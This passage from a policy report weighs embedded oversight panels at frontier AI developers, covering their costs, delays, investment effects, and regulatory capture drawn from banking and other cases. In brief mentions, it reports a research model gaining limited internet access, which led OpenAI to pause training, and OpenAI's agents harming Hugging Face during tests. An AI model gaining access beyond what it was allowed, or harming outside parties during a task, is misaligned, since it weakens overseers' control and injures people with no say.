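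Besides setting up well-known boards, companies also consult outsiders in less visible ways. For *Going public*, Groves, Peppin and colleagues (2023) at the Ada Lovelace Institute in London interviewed 12 people about this for an hour each between September 2022 and January 2023. Nine worked at AI companies, from start-ups to large firms, and three were outside experts.

Most interviewees approved of public participation, for moral or commercial reasons, but could say little about what their own companies did. They mentioned consulting outside experts more than any other method, often about how to make a product easier to use. None of the projects gave participants any power to decide. One employee of a large company recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from the people consulted.

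Interviewees described several obstacles. Participation took time and money, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and employees got little credit for organising it. Companies also had little reason to publish what they had learned, and one interviewee thought that describing the methods could give away intellectual property. General-purpose models made the work harder because members of the public struggled to discuss a system with no specific use. One company held a discussion about AI models in general and concluded that it had been too unfocused to help.

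The researchers sent 47 personal invitations but ended up with a small sample. Many interviewees were already interested in the subject, so they probably knew more about participation than their colleagues. Even they struggled to give examples, so Groves and colleagues thought companies were most likely doing very little of it. But some interviewees may have kept quiet about confidential projects.

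The researchers sorted the methods using the planning scholar Sherry Arnstein's 1969 "ladder" of participation, which runs from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. Surveys were near the bottom, consultation and user testing were in a middle band that Arnstein called tokenism, and citizens' juries were higher up. An embedded panel whose advice a company could ignore without explanation would also belong in the middle band, however much its members knew.

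Companies have since tried more ambitious projects. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for an AI model. Anthropic trained a research model on the results and found that it showed less bias on a standard test than a model trained on the company's own rules, and was about equally capable. Anthropic decided what to ask and how to turn the answers into training material, and the participants had no further role after voting.

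### What gave a seat influence

These cases are a biased sample, because people write more about boards that collapse than about advisers who quietly prevent a mistake. Still, the differences between them help explain their results.

| Outsiders | Information | Security of their seats | Could they publish? | Did the company have to answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Union Pacific's government directors | Every committee of the railroad, but not its builder | Appointed by the president, for about a year | They reported to a minister | Not under the 1864 Act |
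| COMSAT's presidential directors | The same as other directors | Three-year terms | No special right | No, but they had three of 15 votes |
| State directors at Chinese internet firms | The subsidiary's board business | The state chooses them | No known public reports | Yes, where they hold a veto |
| Google's council | None, because it never met | None | Google planned a summary | No |
| Axon's ethics board | Some products in development | Depended on the company | Yes | No |
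| Meta's Oversight Board | What Meta supplies, plus public evidence | Fixed terms, with pay from a trust | Yes | Yes |

Information alone did not give anyone influence. Brooks knew more about the Union Pacific's finances than almost anyone in government and used that knowledge to enrich himself. Axon's board knew about the drones weeks before the public did but could not prevent the announcement.

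Outsiders with secure seats found it easier to criticise the company and stay. Meta's Oversight Board has published hundreds of recommendations and some sharp criticism without being removed, whereas Google abolished its council after nine days. But Meta is still the only contributor to the trust that pays for the board, so in the long run the board depends on Meta's willingness to keep paying.

The right to publish was most useful when the company also had to reply. Axon's board could explain in public why it opposed a product, but the company could change its mind years later without addressing those reasons. Meta has to state whether it accepts each of its board's recommendations, so journalists and the board can later compare what it does with what it said. A private report to a minister puts less pressure on a company, especially if the minister doesn't act on it, though it can contain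 secrets that a public report cannot.

Outsiders' influence depended less on whether they had a vote than on whether the company needed something from the institution behind them. China's regulators can close an app, and the Pentagon can withhold classified work. COMSAT's presidential directors had full voting rights, but the agencies the company depended on dealt with it without going through them. An embedded panel would have no vote, but it could gain influence if a regulator or government customer, before approving or buying a model, asked how the developer had responded to the panel's advice.

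The Union Pacific case also shows that outsiders with a right to attend every committee can still miss important decisions made elsewhere. AI developers use subsidiaries, cloud providers and outside contractors, and a developer could move a sensitive project to one of them without formally breaking its agreement with a panel. The founding document should therefore cover every organisation that trains, tests or runs models on the developer's behalf.

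## Would panels slow innovation or deter investment?

A panel with real influence over a company could cost it money. People in the industry have worried that outsiders would delay new models, leak secrets, take up employees' limited time, unsettle investors, and give an advantage to China or to competitors without panels. Most of them were talking about regulation in general, so their objections don't all apply equally to an advisory panel.

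### Who objects, and who wants outside checks?

*A Dynamic Governance Model for AI* (Carvão, Atir and Ancheva, 2025) draws on 49 interviews with technology executives, policymakers and congressional staff from late 2024 and early 2025. Many executives feared that heavy-handed rules would slow progress and make the United States less competitive. Some also admitted privately that voluntary commitments would not prevent harmful uses of AI.

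The longer working paper on the same interviews concludes that the technology industry does not share one view. A few technology giants, some start-up founders and most venture capitalists were the keenest on fast development and light regulation. But the director of a group of companies that use AI told Carvão and colleagues that its members were "almost inviting" regulation because they wanted consistent rules. The interviews took place before the incidents of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

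The disagreement became public in 2026. In May, Anthropic and OpenAI favoured a voluntary government system for vetting new models, while the investor David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg lobbied President Trump against it, according to Fortune (2026). In June, executives who had supported Trump's deregulation complained that his improvised restrictions were worse than anything his predecessor had proposed (Constantin, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, 2026, citing Politico). By September, technology chief executives were calling for regulation (ABC News, *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation*, 2026).

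KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump's Calls for the Industry to Police Itself* (2026) describes founders and venture capitalists from other parts of the industry at San Francisco's Tech Week in October, celebrating the White House's hands-off approach. At one event, they said the approach would raise profits for companies building AI for defence and security. These companies differ from the frontier developers that would host panels.

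A request for oversight can also be self-interested. Critics quoted in ABC News' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) suspected that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to attract investors before selling shares to the public. Large developers can afford checks that would strain a small competitor. Still, it matters that some of the companies most likely to host a panel have asked for outsiders to check their work.

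### Delay

Dean Ball makes the strongest commercial case against delay. Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and was about to join OpenAI when he wrote *What Should Be Done* for Hyperdimensional in June 2026. He explains that developers spend enormous sums on training a frontier model and earn back much of the money in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and margins shrink. Every week of delay shortens the period when the model earns most.

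That period may be getting shorter. David Robinson, a former leader of OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks". Robinson was arguing for binding law, but opponents can use the same fact. If a model leads its competitors for only two months, a one-month review uses up half its lead.

Ball adds that delay can make people less safe. Developers learn how well their safeguards work by watching many people use a model, and they can then loosen restrictions that prove unnecessary. Wide access also lets more organisations use AI for defence, for example to find flaws in their own software. A panel that always recommended waiting would postpone these benefits too.

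### Secrets and staff time

Much of a developer's advantage is knowledge that people can remember and take elsewhere. A competitor that learned which expensive experiment had failed could avoid repeating it. Trade secret law can punish an official who leaks such information, but the competitor would still have it. Panel members would also eventually take other jobs, perhaps at another developer, and foreign spies would have a dozen more people to target.

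Twelve carefully vetted people would add little to the number who already know a large developer's secrets, and they would not need the most valuable ones, such as model weights. The greater danger may be their written reports, since detailed reports sent to several public bodies would put the company's secrets on computers it does not control. This is another reason to keep the most sensitive papers on the company's premises.

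How much of employees' time a panel takes depends largely on who its members are. Participants in the Harvard interviews distrusted regulators partly because they thought regulators lacked technical expertise and knowledge of the industry. Officials without that knowledge would have to learn it from the researchers the company can least spare. Ball doubts that agencies can hire enough experts on government pay scales, and prefers private auditors licensed by the government.

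Start-ups object to the time that compliance takes. Axios' *Startups fear new AI rules will entrench big tech* (2026) reports a discussion at which Josh Schwartz, who runs a company called Phaselaw, said it was nearly impossible to comply with every privacy law that applied to an organisation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues that state AI laws would add paperwork that large companies can handle more easily than small ones. This is a good reason not to require panels at start-ups, but a weak argument against panels at about five very large developers.

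### Investors' uncertainty

Investors can plan around a known cost much more easily than around an official whose requirements nobody knows. In June 2026, Ball wrote that the federal government had withdrawn public access to Fable, then Anthropic's newest model, and appeared to have asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies. Nobody could tell developers what standard to meet, because the government did not seem to have one.

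Ball thought the damage could spread well beyond AI developers. Companies are building data centres that cost $100 billion on the assumption that developers can sell their models worldwide. Power, battery and other industrial firms are investing to supply those data centres. If investors began to think the government would keep the best models off the market, they might abandon projects across all these industries.

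An advisory panel could not close a market in this way, but investors might still fear that legislators would later give it a veto, or that one private conversation between a member and a regulator would stop a release. Clear written terms would help, especially on when members may go to a regulator and what happens next. Ball observes that even committed libertarians in the cryptocurrency industry came to prefer predictable rules to unpredictable enforcement.

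### China and competitors without panels

Koonin (2026), a former under secretary for science at the US Department of Energy, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that slowing Western developers more than others would be a "strategic abdication". Koonin also explains why banking is an imperfect model. A bank cannot easily escape its supervisors because it needs a charter, deposit insurance and access to the central bank. An AI developer, however, could move abroad, spread its work across several countries or publish its models for anyone to use.

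One senior executive in the Harvard interviews feared that China, which spends billions on subsidies for its AI industry, could use the technology as a weapon. People who share this fear may think even a small delay is too much. A panel in California would not reveal what a Chinese developer was doing or make that developer more careful.

Koonin nevertheless sees "genuine merit" in supervision modelled on bank examiners. He wants frontier developers to keep detailed records of their models' capabilities, tests and incidents, and to share them in confidence with a designated government body. He rejects the idea that such oversight could control AI worldwide, and doubts that pre-release safety tests would work well. An embedded panel would fit much of his plan, though he also wants officials to be able to require fixes.

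Competition between American developers is easier to address than competition from abroad. If one company hosted a panel voluntarily, it alone would bear the cost, and its competitors could release their models first. A law requiring every frontier developer to host a panel would remove most of this disadvantage among American companies.

### What a panel would cost

A rough calculation shows which of these costs matter most. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. The calculation assumes that one developer earns half of that, or $50 billion a year. The other figures in the table are also assumptions, chosen to make the panel fairly expensive.

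| Item | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members | 12 people at $500,000 each, including pay, equipment and support staff | $6 million a year |
| Employees' time | 10 hours a week for each member, 50 weeks a year, at $1,000 an hour | $6 million a year |
| **Whole panel** | | **$12 million a year** |
| Developer's revenue | $50 billion a year | About $960 million a week |
| Extra revenue from a new model | 10 per cent of total revenue | $96 million a week |
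| **Loss from delay** | Half of the extra revenue would have gone on running costs | **$48 million a week** |

A one-week delay to a major release would therefore cost four times the panel's annual cost. The company would lose only the extra revenue from the new model, because customers would keep paying for the old one. The calculation also assumes that competitors keep their release dates, so the company would lose that week of extra revenue permanently.

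The 10 per cent figure is the least certain. If a new model added only 2 per cent to revenue, a week's delay would cost about $10 million, slightly less than the cost of the panel. If it added 30 per cent, the delay would cost $144 million. The loss could be greater if customers switched to a competitor during that week and stayed.

The panel's budget matters little compared with the delays it might cause. The budget of $12 million a year is 0.024 per cent of the developer's revenue, and the 6,000 hours of employees' time equal the work of about three full-time staff. No developer would plausibly move abroad to save that amount, but repeated delays might make it consider moving.

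### When would advice cause delay?

An advisory panel cannot block a model's release, so it causes delay only if the company waits for it. Suppose a developer plans three weeks of final tests and the panel needs ten days to study the results. If members receive results as the tests proceed, they can finish by the planned release date. If they receive everything on the last day and the company waits for them, the release is delayed by ten days, which costs about $69 million. The company could avoid most of this cost by sharing results earlier.

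A company might also wait because the panel has persuaded it that the model is dangerous. Executives have then decided that the delay is worthwhile, as they might after a warning from their own staff. But if the panel's advice turns out to be wrong, the delay is a drawback of having a panel.

Executives may also delay a release when the panel's advice has not persuaded them. A written warning would look terrible after an accident, and shareholders could use it in court. An individual executive might therefore be safest following the panel's recommendation, even if the company would be better off releasing the model.

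The events of June 2026 support this worry. According to Koonin, the executive order that set up the government's voluntary testing framework stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Yet Ball argues that it led to licensing in practice within weeks. Developers had strong reasons to comply because the government could hurt them in other ways. A panel that included officials from the same government could gain a similar unofficial veto.

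The panel's terms could make it less likely that the panel slows innovation or deters investment. They could set a deadline for advice on each release, after which the company may go ahead without it. They could also state that releasing a model against the panel's advice is not in itself a breach of the agreement.

Even with these terms, some delay is likely. If the panel caused one week of delay a year across all the developer's major releases, its total cost would rise from $12 million to $60 million, or only 0.12 per cent of revenue.

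### Worker directors in Germany

No study has measured how an embedded panel affects investment, but German law provides a useful comparison. In *Labor in the Boardroom*, Jäger, Schoefer and Heining (2021) studied a requirement that workers' representatives hold one third of the seats on a company's supervisory board, which oversees the executives, sets their pay and takes part in large financial decisions.

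In August 1994, Germany stopped requiring newly formed stock corporations with fewer than 500 employees to have worker directors. Older companies had to keep theirs. The researchers compared companies formed in the two years before the change with those formed in the two years after. Both groups started in similar conditions, so later differences between them probably came from the law.

A study of companies with worker directors suggests that giving outsiders board seats does not deter investment. NBER's *Worker Representation on Company Boards Raises Investment* (2020), a summary of an earlier version of the study, reports that these companies had 40 to 50 per cent more long-term capital, such as buildings and machinery, than companies without worker directors. They were equally likely to survive, and the researchers found no evidence of lower profits. The abstract of the published version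 is more cautious, concluding that worker directors "if anything" increased investment.

The 2019 version of *Labor in the Boardroom* suggests two explanations. Workers may have used their seats to bargain for investment, or regular contact may have helped workers and owners cooperate. The second would be encouraging for panels, which would also create regular contact. But managers and workers might also have kept money in the company to expand it when shareholders would have preferred to receive it as dividends. The researchers had no data on dividends, so they could not rule this out.

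The German result is good evidence that companies can give board seats to people their shareholders did not choose and still attract capital. It applies only partly to panels. Workers want their employer to grow because their jobs depend on it, whereas a panel member may advise a company to grow more slowly. The reform also affected fairly small companies, most of them in ordinary industries where a delay of a few weeks rarely decides who leads the market.

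### The 50-employee threshold in France

French evidence is less favourable to oversight. Before 2018, a French company took on many new legal duties when it reached 50 employees. It had to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3 per cent of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. *Regulation chills minor (but not radical) technological innovations* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2021) also lists minimum spending on training and a formal plan for mass redundancies.

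*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, examined tax and patent records for 182,347 companies from 1994 to 2007. Larger companies were generally more likely to hold patents, but the share holding them dropped sharply just below 50 employees, apparently because companies avoided innovations that would make them grow past that threshold.

Companies of different sizes may differ in other ways, so the dip alone does not prove this. The researchers also studied how 20,640 manufacturers responded when foreign demand for their exports rose. Higher demand usually led to more patents, but the increase was much smaller at companies with 45 to 49 employees, even though they had the same opportunity to sell more.

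The researchers then used an economic model to estimate that the duties acted like a 2.6 per cent tax on profits and reduced innovation across the economy by 5.7 per cent, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7 to 1.6 per cent. Only minor improvements became less common, because a company that expected to cross the threshold anyway had good reason to try for a breakthrough that would take it far beyond 50 employees.

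Other research conflicts with the finding about breakthroughs, which might otherwise reassure frontier developers. Griffith and Macartney, in a study of multinational companies cited by Aghion and colleagues, found that strong job protection reduced radical innovation but did not affect minor improvements. Economists therefore can't yet say with confidence whether regulation does more harm to research aimed at breakthroughs or at minor improvements.

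The size of the burden in the French study can't be used to estimate the burden of a panel, because a works council and a safety committee take a large share of a 50-person company's time, and a panel would take a tiny share of a frontier developer's. The French duties also applied together, so the study can't isolate the effect of employee representation.

The warning about thresholds applies much better to panels. If a law required panels only above a certain amount of computing power, a developer might train its models just below that level. Legislators could reduce the temptation by scaling the requirement with developer size, for example with a single liaison officer at smaller developers and a full panel at the largest.

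### European data protection law

The best evidence that regulation can deter investors comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018. It governs how organisations handle personal data, and companies that break it face fines of up to 4 per cent of their worldwide revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares investment in young European and American technology companies before and after the law took effect.

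European companies did worse by this comparison, but the estimates changed as the researchers revised their work. The think tank ITIF (2018), citing the first version, reported 18 per cent fewer deals. A DCI press release on later results gave 26.1 per cent fewer deals each month and 33.8 per cent less money per deal. AdExchanger, citing the version published in a journal, reported a 36 per cent fall in investment. All these figures describe the short run.

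*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* found much smaller effects on investment after the EU adopted the law in 2016 than after it took effect two years later. Investment fell most in companies that were newer, relied on data or sold to consumers. Investors seem to have worried most about companies with little money to spend on compliance.

The comparison may exaggerate Europe's loss. If Europe and America each received $100 million and the law then moved $10 million from Europe to America, Europe would lose $10 million, but the gap between the two would grow by $20 million. Some money may well have moved this way. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, found that American investors turned to companies closer to home, although some kept investing in Europe alongside European partners.

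GDPR is a binding law with heavy fines that affects a very large number of organisations, so a few advisory panels with no power to fine anyone should deter investors far less. But the study shows that investors can react quickly to new obligations, and that young companies suffer most. If a legislature created panels at five developers and hinted that start-ups would be next, it could discourage investment in start-ups before any of them had a panel.

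### Can oversight attract investment?

Supporters of oversight reply that investors and customers would rather deal with a company that outsiders have checked. Carvão and colleagues argue that certificates for responsible AI would build trust among both groups. Ball expects that few large corporations would use models from an uncertified developer, and that such a developer would struggle to find insurance. These predictions are reasonable, but neither source measures the effect.

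A panel gives mostly private advice, which would reassure investors less than a certificate would. If it also published a yearly report, the report might reveal problems that drive some investors away, which would hurt the company but help those investors.

Public bodies can also offer help that a company cannot easily buy. An employee of a frontier developer told Carvão and colleagues that the company tested its models with the US AI Safety Institute and Los Alamos National Laboratory. Their help was especially useful in testing for catastrophic risks, because the company probably could not legally have run some of the tests on its own. Panel members with contacts in such laboratories could save a developer time.

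Some supporters argue that regulation can even encourage innovation. Carvão and colleagues cite MIT researchers who told a Senate committee in the 1970s that safety rules make engineers solve problems they would otherwise ignore, and that the rules create markets for the solutions. They also describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek learned to train models more efficiently when American export controls limited its supply of chips. These examples show that constraints sometimes lead to good ideas, but not how often they do, or which ideas companies gave up because of them. An advisory panel would also put much weaker pressure on engineers than a law or a chip shortage.

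Bank supervision provides firmer evidence that oversight need not hold companies back. American banks that received more attention from supervisors grew about as fast as similar banks that received less. But this may not apply to AI companies, which, unlike banks, race to release new products every few months.

The financial case for a panel therefore depends mainly on preventing accidents. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. If such a pause delayed the next major release by 11 days, it would cost the hypothetical developer about $75 million.

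At that price, a panel that cost $12 million a year and caused no delay would pay for itself if it prevented one such pause every six years. A panel that also caused a week's delay each year would have to prevent about four pauses every five years, which is a lot to expect from a group that can only give advice. A worse accident could cost the company far more, through lawsuits and lost customers, so the panel could break even by preventing fewer of them.

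This calculation counts only the company's own losses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents also harmed Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests. A developer has less financial reason to prevent harm to others, so a panel could cost the company more than it saves and still benefit the public enough to justify the expense.

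## Could panel members stay independent?

A panel is worth having only if its members say what they think. The company they advise and the governments that employ them could both discourage them from doing so.

### Jobs and friendships

Regulatory capture, in which overseers come to serve the interests of those they oversee, takes two main forms. The first, material capture, works through money. An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid annoying it, even if nobody there has mentioned a job. The temptation would be strong in frontier AI, because there are few developers and they pay far more than public bodies. If five developers offer most of the best-paid jobs in the field, a panel member who offends one of them loses access to about a fifth of those jobs.

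Cultural capture works through daily contact. James Kwak argues in *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013) that officials listen more readily to people they admire, know socially or see as part of their own group. A panel member might have studied with the company's researchers, and would then eat lunch with them for years. Even an honest member could come to share their outlook without noticing. Conflict-of-interest law does little about this because no money changes hands.

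An advisory panel cannot approve a model, but a developer could still use the panel's silence by telling legislators that public officials had seen a risky plan and raised no objection.

For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked 17 experts how AI companies might capture regulation. Fifteen mentioned companies' ability to set the agenda, nine mentioned their control over information, and seven mentioned officials' regard for the industry's high status. These are only opinions, but they suggest that a company's choice of what to show panel members threatens their independence at least as much as friendships do.

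### What went wrong at the New York Fed

In 2009, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed staff and reported that supervisors deferred too much to the banks they oversaw, which made them less forceful in looking for problems and following up. One employee said they saw "the capture set in" within three weeks on the job.

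Much of Beim's report was about the New York Fed itself. Staff were afraid to contradict their superiors, and the search for consensus weakened their findings. He recommended hiring more outspoken experts and encouraging dissent. The report relied on people's memories after a disaster and did not compare the New York Fed with other agencies, so it can't show how common these problems were. But it suggests that working for a timid employer can weaken a supervisor as much as being on friendly terms with a bank.

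Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, was one of the specialists the New York Fed hired after the crisis. She joined in October 2011, worked on the team supervising Goldman Sachs, and secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings and conversations. ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in September 2014.

Some of the recordings concern a deal that helped the Spanish bank Santander meet European capital requirements. The senior New York Fed official stationed at Goldman called the deal "legal but shady" and arranged a meeting to ask about it. Afterwards, a colleague worried that pressing too hard would discourage Goldman from volunteering such information. An advisory panel would worry about this more than the New York Fed did, because it could not compel the company to disclose anything.

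Segarra also concluded that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. She said her superiors pressed her to change this finding and the New York Fed fired her in May 2012 because she refused. The New York Fed rejected her allegations and said it had fired her for poor performance. Goldman said it did have a policy. Courts threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds, without a trial on the facts. The recordings are good evidence of how some supervisors talked, but they cover only a few months at one bank.

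A clearer case of wrongdoing followed in 2014, when a Goldman employee who had recently left the New York Fed obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague there. Both men pleaded guilty, and Goldman paid New York State's financial regulator $50 million. Former panel members could likewise be useful to a developer because they still have friends on the panel.

### Results that count against the capture story

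*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) compares how strict state and federal supervisors are with the same bank. The two take turns examining many American banks, on a timetable that neither the bank nor the examiners choose. Federal supervisors were nearly twice as likely as state supervisors to lower a bank's rating, and state supervisors later reversed some of these downgrades. States with more lenient supervisors also had higher rates of bank failure.

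The researchers found no support for the idea that state officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks, although the leniency looks like capture. State supervisors seemed to give more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An official who goes easy on a bank because local businesses need loans may be making a mistake, but is not selling favours. Officials from California might feel similar sympathy for AI developers that employ many people and pay a lot of tax there.

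In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used a large collection of CVs to study moves between regulators and private companies. They found that more supervisors left for the private sector when enforcement was intense. If supervisors won jobs by being lenient, more should have left when enforcement was weak. The researchers think banks were probably hiring people who understood the rules. If so, officials have a different temptation, which is to keep the rules complicated so that their knowledge stays valuable.

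The CV study counts moves but doesn't examine supervisors' decisions, so some may still have done favours for future employers. Patent examiners apparently did such favours. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Tabakovic and Wollmann found that US examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them, and to other likely employers. Later inventors cited the extra patents less, which suggests they were of lower quality.

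The difference may arise because a patent examiner decides many applications largely alone, and each decision benefits a particular firm. Bank ratings usually involve a team and a review by senior staff. A panel that agrees on its advice as a group would have similar protection, as long as no member tells the company privately that a plan is fine.

Hirtle and colleagues found that banks that received more attention from supervisors took less risk, which also counts against the idea that supervisors are simply captured by the banks they oversee. Overall, the evidence suggests that close contact can make some officials too lenient, but it does not show that contact does more harm than good.

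### CAISSI and the White House

Governments can also put pressure on panel members. In April 2026, the director of CAISSI, the most obvious American source of members, lost the job within days of being hired, and a replacement resigned after a few months. In June, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report that administration officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the government implemented a new executive order.

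In an August letter to the Commerce Department, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) criticised CAISSI for refusing to publish findings about how Chinese AI manipulates content. The same month, the department dropped a ban on political interference from its scientific integrity policy, according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report*. The change followed a dispute over census data, but the policy applies to every agency in the department.

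In October, the White House planned to take closer control of CAISSI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three senior CAISSI officials to move there and report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, according to the report, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage CAISSI. A White House official said problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions about AI.

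*Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November Associated Press story carried by ABC News, described a request for CAISSI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relied on two former government officials who spoke anonymously. Critics feared that the administration might change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISSI, but said that President Trump had formally established the SI Force and asked his science advisers for a report on AI's risks.

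None of these reports shows that anyone changed a finding. The new arrangement could also have advantages. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and some people told the AP that being closer to the president might bring it more money and prominence. A director who can reach the White House quickly may also be more useful in an emergency. But because the centre has stopped publishing its research, outsiders can't compare what its staff found with what officials later say.

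The informality would be a particular problem for a panel. Its contract could list the offices that may receive a warning, but the list would have little effect if a member also had to brief a White House official by telephone.

### What else might a government want?

An embedded official would know which developer was ahead, which was in trouble and when each planned to release its next model. A government could use this information to help a friendly company win a contract or to time an investigation of an unfriendly one. It could also ask members to look for political bias in a chatbot and ignore an inconvenient safety problem. Even without an improper order, members might notice which subjects interested their superiors, much as Beim's interviewees had learned which opinions were unwelcome.

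Intelligence agencies have their own reasons to want people inside AI companies. When a model finds a flaw in a popular phone, the phone's maker needs to know about it to fix it, but an intelligence agency may want to keep the flaw secret and use it for spying. A panel member from that agency would face a conflict between protecting the public and serving their employer. Executive Order 14409 already creates a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening EO 14409’s Approach to Frontier AI Through Independent Assessment*. A member who took part in that process might learn of a serious danger and be forbidden to tell the rest of the panel.

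CAISI's parent, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has had a similar problem. In 2006, it approved a method that the National Security Agency (NSA) had helped develop for generating the random numbers used in encryption. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden in 2013 suggested that the NSA had built a weakness into the method. The institute told people to stop using it, and withdrew it in 2014. Outside experts then advised the institute to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. Panel members who depended on an intelligence agency for technical knowledge would also have trouble judging or rejecting its advice.

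*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, describes this danger for a different institution, a regulator proposed by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. It would be modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under government supervision. With early access to every frontier model, it would soon hold information important to national security, and foreign spies would try to steal it. If it mishandled that information, it could turn into a branch of the intelligence services without their usual protections. But if it avoided national security matters, dangerous capabilities might go unexamined.

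Nguyen and colleagues recommend settling the rules for classified information before there are any classified findings. A small group with security clearances could tell evaluators about threats without writing the evaluators' tests. Findings would fall into three tiers: public ratings, confidential findings for the developer, and classified details. A panel could use the same tiers, with a rule that members may always tell the company a danger exists, even if its details are classified.

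### Who is neutral enough to judge AI companies?

Private evaluators are a possible alternative if neither companies nor governments can be fully trusted, but people dispute their neutrality too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think existing evaluators are too close to the top AI companies. Critics also object to some evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and many of whose members worry about AI catastrophes.

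METR has faced both complaints. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation in September 2026. An Anthropic employee also left to work at METR. METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended.

These connections are not evidence that METR's findings were wrong. People in the field told Curi that it has always been small and close-knit, and that former employees of frontier developers are well suited to evaluating models. Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the research organisation from which METR later split off, and led AI safety work at the government institute that became CAISI. A panel that excluded everyone with such connections would exclude many of the people who best understand the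 technology.

An evaluator with friends at a developer may be too lenient, while one who entered the field fearing catastrophe may be too harsh. Many consultants sell services to the companies they would judge. Mixing people from these backgrounds with others who have investigated aircraft accidents or medical errors would probably produce fairer advice than searching for someone with no connections.

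A government job does not guarantee independence either. A Senate Commerce Committee document cites a 2024 report that Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook and a prominent supporter of effective altruism, was paying the salaries of fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council and two government departments. The fellows came through a programme that lets outside organisations lend people to federal agencies. The document presents this as undue influence by the technology industry, which is a contentious interpretation. Even if that interpretation is wrong, a panel should publish who pays each member, because a government job title does not always reveal this.

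Laws requiring audits make the question more urgent. In September, California's governor signed laws creating a framework for independent verification organisations and a state register of AI auditors, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) describes evaluators as a new profession that audits AI systems "on behalf of the companies that create them". The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

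Payment is a large part of the problem. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that verifiers whom developers choose and pay have a reason to keep their standards low. Nguyen and colleagues compare this with the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the issuers of the bonds they rated. AI Frontiers would require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it underestimated a risk. This would give insurers a good reason to estimate the losses they cover accurately, but less reason to study a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway.

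### Which remedies work?

Some measures that protect panel members from the company make them more dependent on the government. For example, a member barred from industry jobs for several years will care more about pleasing a public employer.

| Remedy | Company's influence | Government's influence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed terms | Little effect | Weaker, if the law protects the term | A poor member is hard to replace |
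| Rotation | Weaker, because friendships have less time to form | Possibly stronger, if officials choose the next post | Lost knowledge of the company |
| Cooling-off period | Weaker, because a job is further away | Possibly stronger | Fewer good candidates |
| Several public bodies | Weaker | Weaker | Slower decisions and more disputes |
| Funding by levy | Weaker, if no developer pays too large a share | Weaker, if politicians cannot withhold the money | Developers may lobby together to cut it |
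| Comparison across companies | Weaker | Weaker | Staff time and a greater risk of leaks |
| Right to publish | Weaker | Weaker, if members hold the right themselves | The company may share less |

#### Fixed terms

Fixed terms are supposed to prevent what happened to CAISSI in April, but American law may not protect them reliably. In 2025, President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission before their terms ended, although a 1914 law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. State university professors would be harder for a president to remove than federal employees, which is a good reason to include some professors on the panel. Fixed terms do little to stop members from becoming friendly with the company, and there is no direct evidence of how such terms would affect a panel.

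#### Rotation

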